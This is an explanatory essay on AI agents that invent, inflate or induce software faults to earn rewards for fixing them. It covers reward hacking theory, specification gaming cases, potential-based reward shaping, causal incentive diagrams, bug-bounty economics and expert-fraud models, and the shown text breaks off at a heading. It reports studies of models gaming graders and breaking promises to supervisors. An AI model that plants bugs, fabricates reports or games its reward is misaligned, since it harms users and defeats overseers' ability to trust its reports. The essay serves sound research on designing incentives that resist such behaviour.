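# Agents that manufacture the problems they are rewarded for solving

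## How an agent can manufacture a problem

A manufactured problem is one that someone invents, exaggerates or causes, then reports or fixes for a reward. People who are paid both to diagnose problems and to repair them have long been open to suspicion of doing this. The suspicion now extends to AI agents, which are programs that run on a language model and can read software, look for faults in it and change it without waiting for a person.

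Suppose a company uses such an agent to maintain its software. Users file tickets, each describing one thing to fix. The agent may also open tickets, and it earns one point for every ticket it closes. In a week when the agent behaves honestly, users file seven tickets, the agent finds three more faults while it works, and it fixes all ten. Here is that week beside three others, with made-up numbers.

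| Week | Points | Genuine faults repaired | The remaining tickets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 10 | 10 | None |
| Inventing | 25 | 10 | 15 faults that do not exist, each "fixed" with a harmless extra check |
| Inflating | 25 | 10 | 15 spelling slips in programmers' notes, described as faults that users will run into |
| Inducing | 25 | 10 | 15 bugs that the agent put in on Monday and took out by Friday |

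A manager who looks only at the points sees one ordinary week and three excellent ones. Users got the same ten repairs each week, and in the last week they also had fifteen extra bugs for some days. The table probably understates the harm, since it assumes that the extra tickets take no time. If they do take time, the agent gains by dropping the slowest of the users' tickets, because an imaginary fault is much quicker to close than a real one.

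An invented problem does not exist. An inflated problem exists but matters less than the agent reports. An induced problem is real, but the agent either caused it or left it in place so that it would return. Leaving a problem in place requires no sabotage. For example, the agent can patch a crash just well enough to close the ticket, then receive a new ticket when the crash returns the next week.

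### Reporter, fixer and judge

Each of these tricks depends on who does which job. The reporter says there is a problem, the fixer repairs it, and the judge decides whether either of them earns a reward.

Inventing a problem starts with reporting it. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, so a reporter with no other role can profit from an invented flaw if the judge pays without checking. The ticket scheme awards points only for repairs, so the reporter must also be the fixer to profit. The same holds for inflation, except that if serious tickets earned more points than trivial ones, an agent could profit just by setting the severity label on tickets that others had opened and it was going to close.

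An agent with access to the code can induce a problem by adding a bug, even if someone else reports the problems. The bug is real, so a user will run into it and file an honest ticket, and a judge who runs the program will see it fail. An independent reporter and a careful judge would stop most invented problems, but not induced ones. To catch an induced problem, the judge has to know whether the bug was there before the agent started. The agent benefits from adding a bug only if it gains more from the repair than it loses from the breakage.

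An agent that also acts as judge has nobody to convince. It can open an empty ticket, close it and collect.

Agents that open their own tickets already exist. According to the documentation of Beads, an issue tracker for coding agents, agents that use it automatically file issues for work they discover as they go. The code-hosting company GitHub describes a "CI Doctor" agent that investigates failed automatic test runs, opens issues with a diagnosis and suggests fixes. People merged 9 of the 13 code changes it proposed. Humans still judge the work in this system, because GitHub's documentation leaves approvals and merges to the user. That is a real barrier, though a person who approves a tidy change may not have asked whether anyone needed it. Such a system would become the ticket example if a team simply rewarded it for the number of tickets it closed.

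### What a reward does to an agent

In AI, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, from a thermostat-like controller to a program that reads and writes files. A reward is a number that scores what the agent did. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gets positive reward for moving a mug towards the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to make its reward large over time. The agent's policy is the way it ends up behaving in each situation.

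With language models the procedure is fairly mechanical. In the version that Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, used, the model attempts the same task several times and a grader scores each attempt. The training program then computes an "advantage" for each attempt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. The program then adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

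For example, suppose the ticket agent makes eight attempts at one user's ticket. Seven attempts repair the fault and earn 1 point each. The eighth repairs the fault, then opens and closes a ticket for a fault that does not exist, and earns 2. The mean is 1.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the eighth attempt gets an advantage of roughly +2.6 and each of the others gets roughly −0.4. Training then pushes the model away from the other seven attempts, even though their work was good. The advantages are the same whatever the reason for the extra ticket, which the agent may have opened because it misread the code.

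This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward while defeating its purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It distinguishes the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from a proxy, which is what the designer measures. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. The number of closed tickets is hackable, because an agent that swaps one real repair for two imaginary ones raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Finding a better proxy is hard. The paper proves that if the agent may follow any policy, including randomised ones, two differing reward functions can be unhackable only when one of them is constant, giving the same reward whatever the agent does. The theorem guarantees that a bad policy exists,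 but leaves open whether training will produce it.

That second question depends partly on how good the learner is. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 cases of agents that did what a task literally specified but not what its designers intended. In one, a robot arm was rewarded for the height of a red brick's underside, and it flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. They attribute such behavior to how designers specify tasks, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They also warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. A ticket scheme that worked well with one agent may therefore fail with a more capable one.

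### Dirt on the floor

The idea that a machine might make work for itself predates any agent that could do so. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) consider a vacuum-cleaning agent scored by the amount of dirt it picks up. They warn in a footnote that "some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning", clean it up quickly and score well. In a later edition of the chapter, the example appears in the main text, and the agent instead dumps the dirt it has cleaned up back on the floor and cleans it up again.

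The later edition also proposes a remedy, which is to reward the clean floor itself, for instance with one point per clean square per time step. The chapter's toy world has two squares and runs for 1,000 steps. The agent can only move left, move right or suck up dirt, so it can't make a mess to clean up. If it also had a "dump" action and both squares started dirty, a reward of one point per load of dirt sucked up would give 2 points to an agent that only cleans. An agent that cleans both squares and then keeps dumping dirt on one of them and cleaning it up again would get about 500. Rewarding clean squares instead would give the first agent almost 2,000 points and the second about 1,500.

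Rewarding an agent for a clean floor works as long as somebody can check how clean the floor is, which Russell and Norvig conceded in 1995 takes more trouble than weighing dirt. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with an office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for not seeing any messes, it might simply close its eyes. If it earns reward for cleaning messes, "it may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". Rewarding repairs therefore tempts an agent to create problems, while rewarding the appearance of order tempts it to hide them. For example, a company that switched from rewarding closed tickets to rewarding a short list of open ones would give its agent a reason to stop reporting real faults.

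Both robots are thought experiments, but Dharna and colleagues collected accounts of trained agents doing something similar in video games. In a set of combat tasks based on StarCraft II, designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. One type of enemy unit regrows its shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led that work, recalls that the agents learned to leave these units alive, let their shields recover and then damage them again, repeatedly. This is a less overt form of the induced problem, in which the agent could finish the job but leaves it unfinished because doing so keeps earning reward.

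The boat in the game CoastRunners is a borderline case. It circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored 20 percent higher than human players on average without finishing the race. The targets reappeared on their own, so the boat neither created nor preserved them. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a designer has to examine the environment as well as the reward, since a different layout of targets would probably have removed the incentive to circle. For software, the corresponding questions are whether faults can recur and whether the agent can make them recur.

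### Error, habit or strategy

When the ticket agent reports a fault that doesn't exist, it may have made an honest error. It may also have a habit, left by training, of reporting faults whether or not a report will earn anything now. Or it may be following a strategy, reporting the fault because it expects a reward. Only habit and strategy count as manufacture here, because only they result from the reward.

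Language models often introduce errors into issue reports, and this can happen without any reward. In *Building Pi With Pi* (2026), Armin Ronacher, a programmer who works on the coding agent Pi, describes a stream of reports in which a person saw something go wrong and a language model then rewrote the observation. These reports contain guessed causes and unreliable instructions for reproducing the fault, all stated with great confidence. When Ronacher gives Pi such a report, Pi treats the wrong diagnosis as evidence and follows it, even when explicitly told to distrust any analysis in the report. A false report can therefore lead to a change in working code, even though no one tried to gain by it.

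For habits, the best evidence among these studies comes from Soubki and colleagues. They borrow an equation from evolutionary biology, where it describes how the average of some trait shifts between generations. In its simplest form it reads

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $s$ measures how strongly an output shows the trait, $\omega$ is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before, and $\Delta T$ is the change in the trait's average level. A trait spreads if it tends to occur in the outputs that training favours. It need not have helped to earn the reward.

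They tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a user's hint, and the reward, which was accurate in every run, depended only on whether the answer was correct. Across training runs, they varied how often the hint was right, from 10 to 90 percent. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When the training hints were right only 10 or 25 percent of the time, hints had almost no effect. The example question has four options, so a hint that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than a guess, which may explain why hints had an effect only above that rate.

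The same thing could happen in bug-finding. If nearly all the code in training contains a fault, reporting a fault is nearly always part of a rewarded answer, and the model may go on reporting faults when the code is sound. In coding agents, this could show up as action bias, a tendency to change something even when the agent should do nothing. This is an extrapolation from a very small model doing sums, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject matter.

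Strategy is harder to establish, because an agent that wants to please its grader and an agent that wants to do the job behave identically whenever the grader rewards doing the job. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) address this by changing what the model believes. They train two copies of a model, each on thousands of synthetic documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learns that the grader rewards some behaviour and that the developer or users prefer its opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. If each copy then does what it believes the grader rewards, beliefs about the grader are driving the behaviour. They instil the beliefs through training because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test.

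The models included saved copies from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. In one task, the model had to either break a promise to its supervisor or leave its work unfinished. An early copy broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished work, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late copy, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. Before it saw any of the synthetic documents, the late copy already broke its promise at close to the higher rate, so by default it behaved much like a model that expects to be rewarded for finishing.

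Diverse training may lead an agent to learn a strategy of working out what the grader rewards, even where a habit would be enough. This is still a hypothesis, suggested by the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*. A habit earns reward in the kind of task that formed it, while the strategy can earn reward in any task, so more diverse training favours the strategy even if it starts out rare.

The same methods would work on the ticket agent. Researchers could give it sound code and count its false reports. If most of these disappear once the agent can run the program, they were errors, and the agent was probably missing real faults too. If they persist, researchers could compare agents trained on different mixtures of broken and sound code. If the false reports come from habit, their rate should vary with the mixture. Researchers could then lead one copy of the agent to believe that graders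 reward closed tickets while users want working code left alone, and lead another to believe the opposite. A strategic agent will file more reports in the first case, while a merely habitual one will file about as many in both.

Mixed cases will be common. An agent that is unsure whether a fault is real may report it partly because it could be real and partly because it expects a point for reporting it. Induced problems are even harder to classify, because a bug that the agent introduced by accident and later repaired leaves the same record as one it planted. Telling them apart would require checking, across many tickets, whether the rate of such bugs changes with the reward the agent expects for fixing them.

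## Theory: when paying for repairs pays for breakage

The smallest model that shows when an agent gains by planting a bug has two states, working and broken. At each time step, the agent either leaves the system as it is or switches it to the other state. It earns 1 point each time it switches the system from broken to working and loses no points for the reverse. A discount factor γ makes later points count for less. With γ = 0.9, a point one step away counts as 0.9, and a point two steps away as 0.81.

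Suppose the system works at the start. An agent that leaves it alone earns 0 forever. An agent that breaks it in the first step and repairs it in the second earns a point with weight 0.9, and can then do the same again. The endless loop is worth

$$0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots = \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 4.74$$

so under this reward the best policy is to keep breaking a system that works.

An agent gains most from causing faults when the system rarely fails by itself. If a working system fails by itself in one step out of ten, an honest agent that waits for faults and repairs them earns about 0.83. If the system fails by itself half the time, the honest agent earns about 3.10. The looping agent earns 4.74 in both cases.

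Bad repairs have the same effect as sabotage. Suppose an agent starts with a broken system and can choose between a repair that lasts and one that fails by the next step. With the lasting repair, it earns a total of 1 point. With the repair that keeps failing, it earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 and so on, about 5.26 points in total, without ever having to break anything.

Limiting payments helps only partly. If the owner pays for just one repair, the agent still does better to break the system once (0.9) than to leave it alone (0). *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that an agent can't collect one-time bonuses repeatedly, but the bonuses can still change which course of action it prefers. Charging for breakage works better. In this model, any charge above 0.9 per breakage makes the loop unprofitable, provided the judge notices every breakage. If the judge notices one in ten,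 the charge has to exceed 9.

### Paying for the change in condition

Researchers in reinforcement learning met this problem while trying to speed up training. An agent learns slowly when its only reward comes at the end of a long task, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm did this in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Part of each circle led towards the goal and earned reward, while the rest carried no penalty. An agent that is rewarded for repairs and not punished for breakage can likewise keep earning reward by breaking things and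 repairing them.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and sets the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ at

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Their theorem states that adding such a bonus to any reward leaves the optimal policies as they were. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over $T$ steps:

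$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because the potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. As $T$ grows, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks towards zero, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy that starts in the same state therefore loses the same amount, and no detour can add to the total. Klassen notes that this holds for bad policies as well as optimal ones, so a policy that was nearly optimal stays nearly optimal.

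Here are the two kinds of bonus side by side, with Φ(working) = 1 and Φ(broken) = 0.

| What the agent does | Point per repair | Potential-based bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves it working | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Breaks it | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Repairs it | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Leaves it broken | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |

Breaking the system and then repairing it now earns −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19. Leaving it alone for two steps earns the same amount, −0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.19, so the bonus no longer favours breakage.

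The potential-based bonus removes the incentive to break things only if it replaces the point per repair. If the owner keeps that point and adds the bonus, the loop is worth 4.74 − 1 = 3.74 and leaving the system alone is worth −1, so the agent goes on breaking things. By the theorem, adding the bonus doesn't change which policy is best under the existing reward, whether that reward is good or bad. If the bonus is the only reward, the agent has no reason to prefer any policy, because from a working start every policy earns −1 in total, including breaking the system and walking away.

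So the owner still needs a sound basic reward. One candidate is Russell and Norvig's clean-floor reward, which here gives 1 point for every step that ends with the system working. Leaving a working system alone then earns 10, and the break-and-repair loop earns 4.74. Adding the potential-based bonus lowers both totals by 1, to 9 and 3.74, so the order and the gap stay the same. The bonus's only use is to help the agent learn. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for several learning algorithms the bonus has the same effect as changing the agent's starting estimates of how good each action is.

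Another option is to give no bonuses. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language model, gives a version of the theorem for tasks of fixed length. It adds that rewards for particular patterns of action can change which policy is best, and "make a repair" is such a pattern. Its experiments reward only the quality of the final result. Learning from that reward alone is slow on long tasks, which is the problem shaping was meant to solve.

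### What the judge has to see

The theorem holds only under certain conditions. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which applies it to agents that act over several turns, requires the bonus to use the same discount as the agent's total reward, and the potential to be zero once the task has ended. If the discounts differ, the agent can again earn more by breaking the system and repairing it than by leaving it alone. For example, if the agent's rewards carry no discount but the bonus uses γ = 0.9, leaving the system alone for two steps earns −0.2, while breaking and repairing it earns −1 + 0.9 = −0.1.

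The hardest condition to meet is that Φ depends on the true state of the system. The judge has to know at every moment whether the system works, including just before the agent touched it. In a ticket scheme, the judge usually learns of a fault when someone files a ticket, and has to guess how long the fault has existed.

Suppose the judge treats every newly reported fault as an old one. When the agent breaks the system, the judge records the step as "left it working", for a reward of −0.1. The agent then reports the fault and receives 0.9 for the repair. The two steps total −0.1 + 0.81 = 0.71, against −0.19 for leaving the system alone, so sabotage yields more reward even though the bonus formula has the right form.

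Suppose instead that the judge treats every newly reported fault as a fresh breakage and penalizes it. This removes the incentive for sabotage, but also the incentive to report and repair old bugs. An agent that discovers an old bug gets −1 for reporting it and 0.9 for repairing it, a discounted total of −0.19, which is the same as it gets for saying nothing. If the work takes any effort, the agent does better to keep quiet. A judge who sees only tickets must either reward sabotage or fail to reward honest repair, because the honest finder and the saboteur file the same ticket. A judge who knew the true state would have set Φ at 0 from the start for the old bug, and would reward its repair with 0.9 without a penalty first.

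Some training environments do give the judge this knowledge. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, build tasks for coding agents by writing the answer first. In one task, a program generates a complete and correct data warehouse for a retailer, then corrupts the files in ways that it records, and the agent receives only the corrupted files. After every turn, a grader compares the agent's work with the hidden original and computes a potential between 0 and 1. The agent's reward is

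$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{passes}] + 0.25\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\right] = \mathbb{1}[\text{passes}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

where the first term is 1 if the submitted work passes the final check and 0 otherwise. The second equality holds because the untouched files have a potential of 0. An agent that wrecks finished work worth 0.2 of potential loses 0.05, and gets 0.05 back when it restores it. Hu and colleagues depart from the theorem on purpose by keeping the potential at the end of the task, so that an unfinished attempt earns partial credit. This changes which policies are optimal, but the reward still depends only on the final state of the files, so a detour through breakage earns nothing.

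The designers' method works because they damaged the files themselves before the agent started, so they had a hidden correct copy to compare its work with. A company with a ten-year-old codebase has no such copy.

The theorem compares policies that start from the same state, so it also doesn't cover an agent that can affect the state in which its next session starts. The total bonus is −1 from a working start but 0 from a broken one. If the judge starts a new account every Monday, an agent that cares about its total over many weeks gains by leaving a hidden bug on Friday. Keeping a single account across all the weeks would remove this incentive, at least for bugs that somebody eventually finds.

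### Faults that exist only in a report

An invented problem never changes the state of the system, so a judge who rewards agents based on the system's true state gives no reward for it. Bug bounties instead pay for reports, and someone has to read each report to find out what it is worth.

Let $B$ be the bounty and $p$ the chance that the judge accepts the report. Let $c$ be the cost of preparing and filing it, and $d$ a penalty for a rejected report. Filing pays when

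$$pB - (1-p)d - c > 0$$

or equivalently when $p$ is greater than $(c+d)/(B+d)$. Take a bounty of $500 and a reporter whose reports have a 5 percent chance of acceptance. The figures are made up.

| Cost of filing | Penalty | Expected gain per report | Acceptance chance needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40 | None | −$15.00 | 8% |
| $1 | None | +$24.00 | 0.2% |
| $1 | $30 | −$4.50 | 5.8% |

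When a convincing report took $40 worth of someone's time, that cost kept out everyone with less than an 8 percent chance of winning the $500 bounty, so the scheme needed no rule to exclude them. Under the same rules, a language model that writes the report for $1 removes most of this barrier, so even a reporter with a 0.5 percent chance now profits. A thousand such reports cost $1,000 and bring in five bounties on average, or $2,500, and the judge also has to read the 995 that fail.

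A $30 penalty restores most of the barrier, but it also falls on honest people who are unsure. A researcher who spends $200 worth of time on a report with a 42 percent chance of acceptance expects to gain $10 without the penalty and to lose about $7 with it.

For a flaw the reporter made up, $p$ is the chance that the judge fails to notice. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models the extreme case, in which an agent reports its own results and nobody verifies them, so any positive bonus makes "success" the best report, whatever happened. If a judge does check reports, but filing costs only $1 and fakes carry no penalty, the judge would have to catch more than 99.8 percent of fakes to make inventing a flaw for a $500 reward unprofitable. For a flaw the reporter only guessed at, $p$ also includes the chance that the guess is right. The formula treats invented and guessed flaws alike.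 Someone who files twenty guesses because one will probably pay is responding to the reward, so the other nineteen count as manufactured even if none is a deliberate lie.

The same arithmetic applies to exaggerating a flaw's severity when critical flaws earn a larger bounty than minor ones. If an honest report of a minor flaw has a 90 percent chance of earning $50, it is worth $45 on average. If calling the same flaw critical has a 15 percent chance of earning $500, that report is worth $75. A judge who catches the exaggeration might downgrade the report and still pay the $50, in which case the reporter risks nothing by exaggerating.

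All this assumes that somebody responds to the payment, and the language model itself may not. Su ran 240 trials with two models on 60 tasks and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. The experiment measured success, so it doesn't show whether a promised bounty makes a model's reports less honest. But even if the prompt has no effect on the model, the formula can still describe behaviour, because the person who runs the agent and keeps the bounty responds to it, and training that uses the payment as its reward will shape the model accordingly.

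### Tracing the incentive

Some of these incentives are visible before anyone puts numbers on them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node stands for the agent's decision, another for its reward, and the rest for anything else that matters. For this purpose the choice of a whole policy can count as one decision. Payment per repair looks like this:

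```
                   ┌──► faults in the code ──┐
agent's decision ──┤                         ├──► payment
                   └──► repair work ─────────┘
```

The question is whether the agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on the faults, which means that controlling them is a tool for raising its reward. Everitt and colleagues define this with a counterfactual. There is such an incentive on a quantity $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and given what the agent observes,

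$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_a}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U\,]$$

Here $U$ is the agent's reward, and $U_{X_a}$ is what the reward would be if $X$ alone took the value it would have had under some other decision $a$. In the two-state model, if the looping agent's repair work stayed the same but the code were in the state it would have had if left alone, there would be nothing to repair, and the payment would fall from 4.74 to 0. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the faults.

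Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the reward. Whether the incentive is present then depends on the numbers, but no choice of numbers can create it without the path. The same path exists when the owner pays for every step in which the system works, though that payment gives the agent a reason to prevent faults. So the diagram can show that the agent has no incentive to influence the faults, but it can't show whether the agent wants more of them or fewer. They acknowledge that the method can't compare the strengths of different incentives and that it requires knowing what causes what.

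Their own example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Such a system has an incentive to change its users' opinions, since some opinions make clicks easier to predict. The remedy is to reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, based on what the user was like before the system had any influence. The equivalent for software would be a list of faults that somebody drew up before the agent had access, with payment only for repairing faults on the list:

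```
faults listed before the agent began ──┐

├──► payment
agent's decision ──► repair work ──────┘
```

The diagram now has no arrow from the agent's decision to the faults it can earn money from. This holds only if the list was made before the agent got access, just as the click model must not reflect the effects of earlier manipulation. The drawback is that the agent earns nothing for finding new faults.

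*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this remedy into a general training method. The method rewards the agent only for the part of its effect that does not pass through some "delicate" quantity, which here would be the faults. To calculate that part, the designer needs a default action, such as leaving the code alone, and a causal model that can simulate what the faults would have been under the default. The simulation is necessary because experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single time step.

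Software is a comparatively good place to try this because version control keeps the old code, and anyone can run a new test on it to see whether a fault was already there. This gets harder over months as other programmers build on the agent's changes, and eventually nobody can tell which faults the project would have had without the agent.

A more basic difficulty is that the agent may still affect the delicate quantity by accident, even though the method stops it from using that quantity as a means to reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the quantity to be "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure in the right places, yet survives being used as a mallet. Code is not stable in this sense, because ordinary edits often break it. An agent paid only for fixing old faults has no reason to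 plant new ones, but it also has no reason to avoid them. An owner who wants careful work must therefore charge the agent for new faults as well. This restores a path from the agent's decision through the faults to its payment, but now the incentive is to avoid creating faults.

### Would training find the loop?

One could accept all the calculations so far and still doubt that they matter, because they concern the best policy under a given reward, and training often stops well short of it. Skalse and colleagues do not assume that agents find optimal policies. A coding agent might never try breaking something in order to repair it.

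This defence fails in the two-state model, because an agent that acts at random breaks and then repairs the system in its first two steps one time in four. In a real codebase, however, the agent would have to introduce a bug, notice it, report it and repair it within a single attempt. Suppose it does so with probability $q$, and that training compares eight attempts at a time, as in the earlier ticket example. The chance that a group contains at least one such attempt is $1 - (1-q)^8$. If $q$ is 1 percent, about 77 groups in a thousand would contain one. If $q$ is one in a million, only about one group in 125,000 would. Once such an attempt occurs and earns extra reward, training makes the behaviour more likely.

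The objection depends on how rare the first examples are, and accidents probably make them fairly common. Coding agents accidentally introduce bugs and then repair them during ordinary work. If the scheme rewards those repairs, it rewards the whole sequence, including the mistake, even though no agent planned it.

Some evidence suggests that models can drift toward this behavior in training even when repairs earn no extra reward. A reward for the final answer alone is the same whether a model keeps a correct answer or discards it and then recovers it. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, found that models trained on such a reward discarded and recovered correct answers increasingly often. A reward for self-correction would give them an incentive to do so.

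Agents do find simpler ways to collect extra reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the agent learned to collect bonuses for how it worked without getting more answers right. By step 1,302 its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. The paper proposes giving the bonuses only when the answer is correct, on the grounds that adjusting their size would just move the problem elsewhere. This would stop an agent from collecting repair bonuses on software that doesn't work, but it wouldn't stop the break-and-repair loop, because each round ends with working software.

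If agents don't find the loop in a small trial, that is weak evidence that they won't find it in a larger one. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size, and only in models that had learned to predict what the grader would accept. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed and the proxy kept rising. They also cite nine deliberately imperfect rewards, five of which led to hacking.

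Language models may not need trial and error to learn that they can earn rewards by creating problems and then fixing them. The late copy of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested changed its behaviour according to what it had read about its grader. An agent that can read a ticket scheme's payment rules could work out what a planted bug is worth before planting one.

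## Experiments on human experts who both diagnose and repair

Mechanics and dentists both diagnose problems and sell the repairs, so they can profit from unnecessary work, and their customers often can't tell afterwards whether they needed it. Economists call such a service a credence good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods to an older list of goods that buyers can judge by inspecting them, such as clothes, or by using them, such as wine. Driving a repaired car doesn't show the owner whether all the work was necessary, because the car would run just as well if the mechanic had replaced twice as many parts as needed.

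The customer could take the diagnosis to somebody else for the repair, but that costs extra. Darby and Karni pointed out that a mechanic who has opened a transmission to see what is wrong can repair it more easily than a rival who has to open it again. A coding agent that has just read a program has the same advantage over a second agent that would have to read it from the start.

### Three kinds of fraud

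*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) presents a model that reproduces much of the earlier theory. In it, a customer knows that something is wrong but not whether the fault is minor or major. A cheap treatment cures only the minor fault, while an expensive one cures either. The expert learns which fault it is and can then cheat in three ways.

| Fraud | What the expert does | Kind of manufactured problem |
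| --- | --- | --- |
| Overtreatment | Gives the expensive treatment for a minor fault | Inflated, or invented if there was no fault at all |
| Overcharging | Gives the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one | Inflated, but only on the bill |
| Undertreatment | Gives the cheap treatment for a major fault | Induced, if the expert earns again when the fault returns |

Undertreatment is the weakest parallel to manufacturing problems for reward. In the model, an expert undertreats to save the cost of proper work, and the customer doesn't come back with the same fault. The expert in the model also can't break something that was working. This research is therefore mainly relevant to exaggerated and invented problems.

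The kind of fraud an expert commits depends on what the customer can see. Suppose a car needs only a minor repair, the garage gets paid only if the car runs afterwards, and the customer can't see the work. The garage will do the minor repair and bill for a major one, since doing the major repair would add to its costs. If the customer asks for the old parts back, the garage can no longer bill for parts it didn't replace. It may then replace good parts if it earns more on the bigger job.

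### When honesty pays

Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that prices alone can make an expert honest if three conditions hold. First, customers must all have the same risk of a major fault and value a cure equally. Second, they must be committed to accepting treatment from whoever made the diagnosis. Third, there must be either liability or verifiability. Liability means the expert has to cure the fault, which rules out undertreatment. Verifiability means the customer can check which treatment the expert gave, which rules out overcharging.

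The numbers in this example come from *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), which tested the theory in a laboratory. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and the expensive one costs 6. A cure is worth 10 to the customer, and half of all customers have the major fault. The expert posts a price for each treatment, and the customer then decides whether to trade. The expert and the customer each get 1.6 if they don't trade.

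Here are three price lists under verifiability alone.

| Prices, cheap and expensive | Expert's margins | What a selfish expert does | Expert's average profit | Customer's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 and 10 | 4 and 4 | Treats the actual fault | 4 | 2 |
| 6 and 8 | 4 and 2 | Always gives the cheap treatment | 4, if anyone enters | −1 |
| 3 and 8 | 1 and 2 | Always gives the expensive treatment | 2 | 2 |

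Customers can work out from the prices what the expert will do. At prices of 6 and 8 they expect to lose money, so they stay away. At 3 and 8 they accept, but the expert earns only half as much as at 6 and 10. An expert who can't hide the incentive therefore does best by removing it with prices that earn the same margin on both treatments.

However, equal margins only make the expert indifferent. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent expert chooses the right treatment. The potential-based bonus also leaves the agent indifferent when it is the only reward.

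The model also assumes that every customer has a fault and that the expert has to treat it. If a customer had no fault, then at prices of 6 and 10 the expert would earn 4 by treating them anyway and nothing by sending them home. Honesty would be equally profitable only if the expert also earned 4 for reporting that nothing was wrong. Equal margins on repairs can therefore discourage experts from exaggerating a fault while still rewarding them for inventing one.

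Under liability alone, the expert gives the cheapest treatment that works and always charges the higher price. Customers expect this, so the higher price acts as a flat fee. At a fee of 8, the customer gains 2 and the expert earns 4 after average costs of 4. Half the bills are false, but the expert does no unnecessary work. With both protections, the expert has no incentive to overtreat as long as the margin on the expensive treatment is no larger than the margin on the cheap one.

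With neither protection, a selfish expert gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. The cheap treatment cures half the customers, so it is worth 5 on average, and with whole-number prices nobody would pay more than 3 for it. The expert would then earn a profit of 1, less than the 1.6 from not trading, so the market collapses.

A flat fee also depends on customers staying after the diagnosis, because those with minor faults subsidise those with major ones. If customers could leave, a rival could draw away everyone with a minor fault by selling just the cheap treatment at a lower price. Experts would then specialise, and some customers would pay for two diagnoses. If customers differ in their risk of a major fault, an expert without competitors can gain by offering low-risk customers an honest diagnosis and selling high-risk ones the expensive treatment without a proper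 diagnosis.

### The laboratory test

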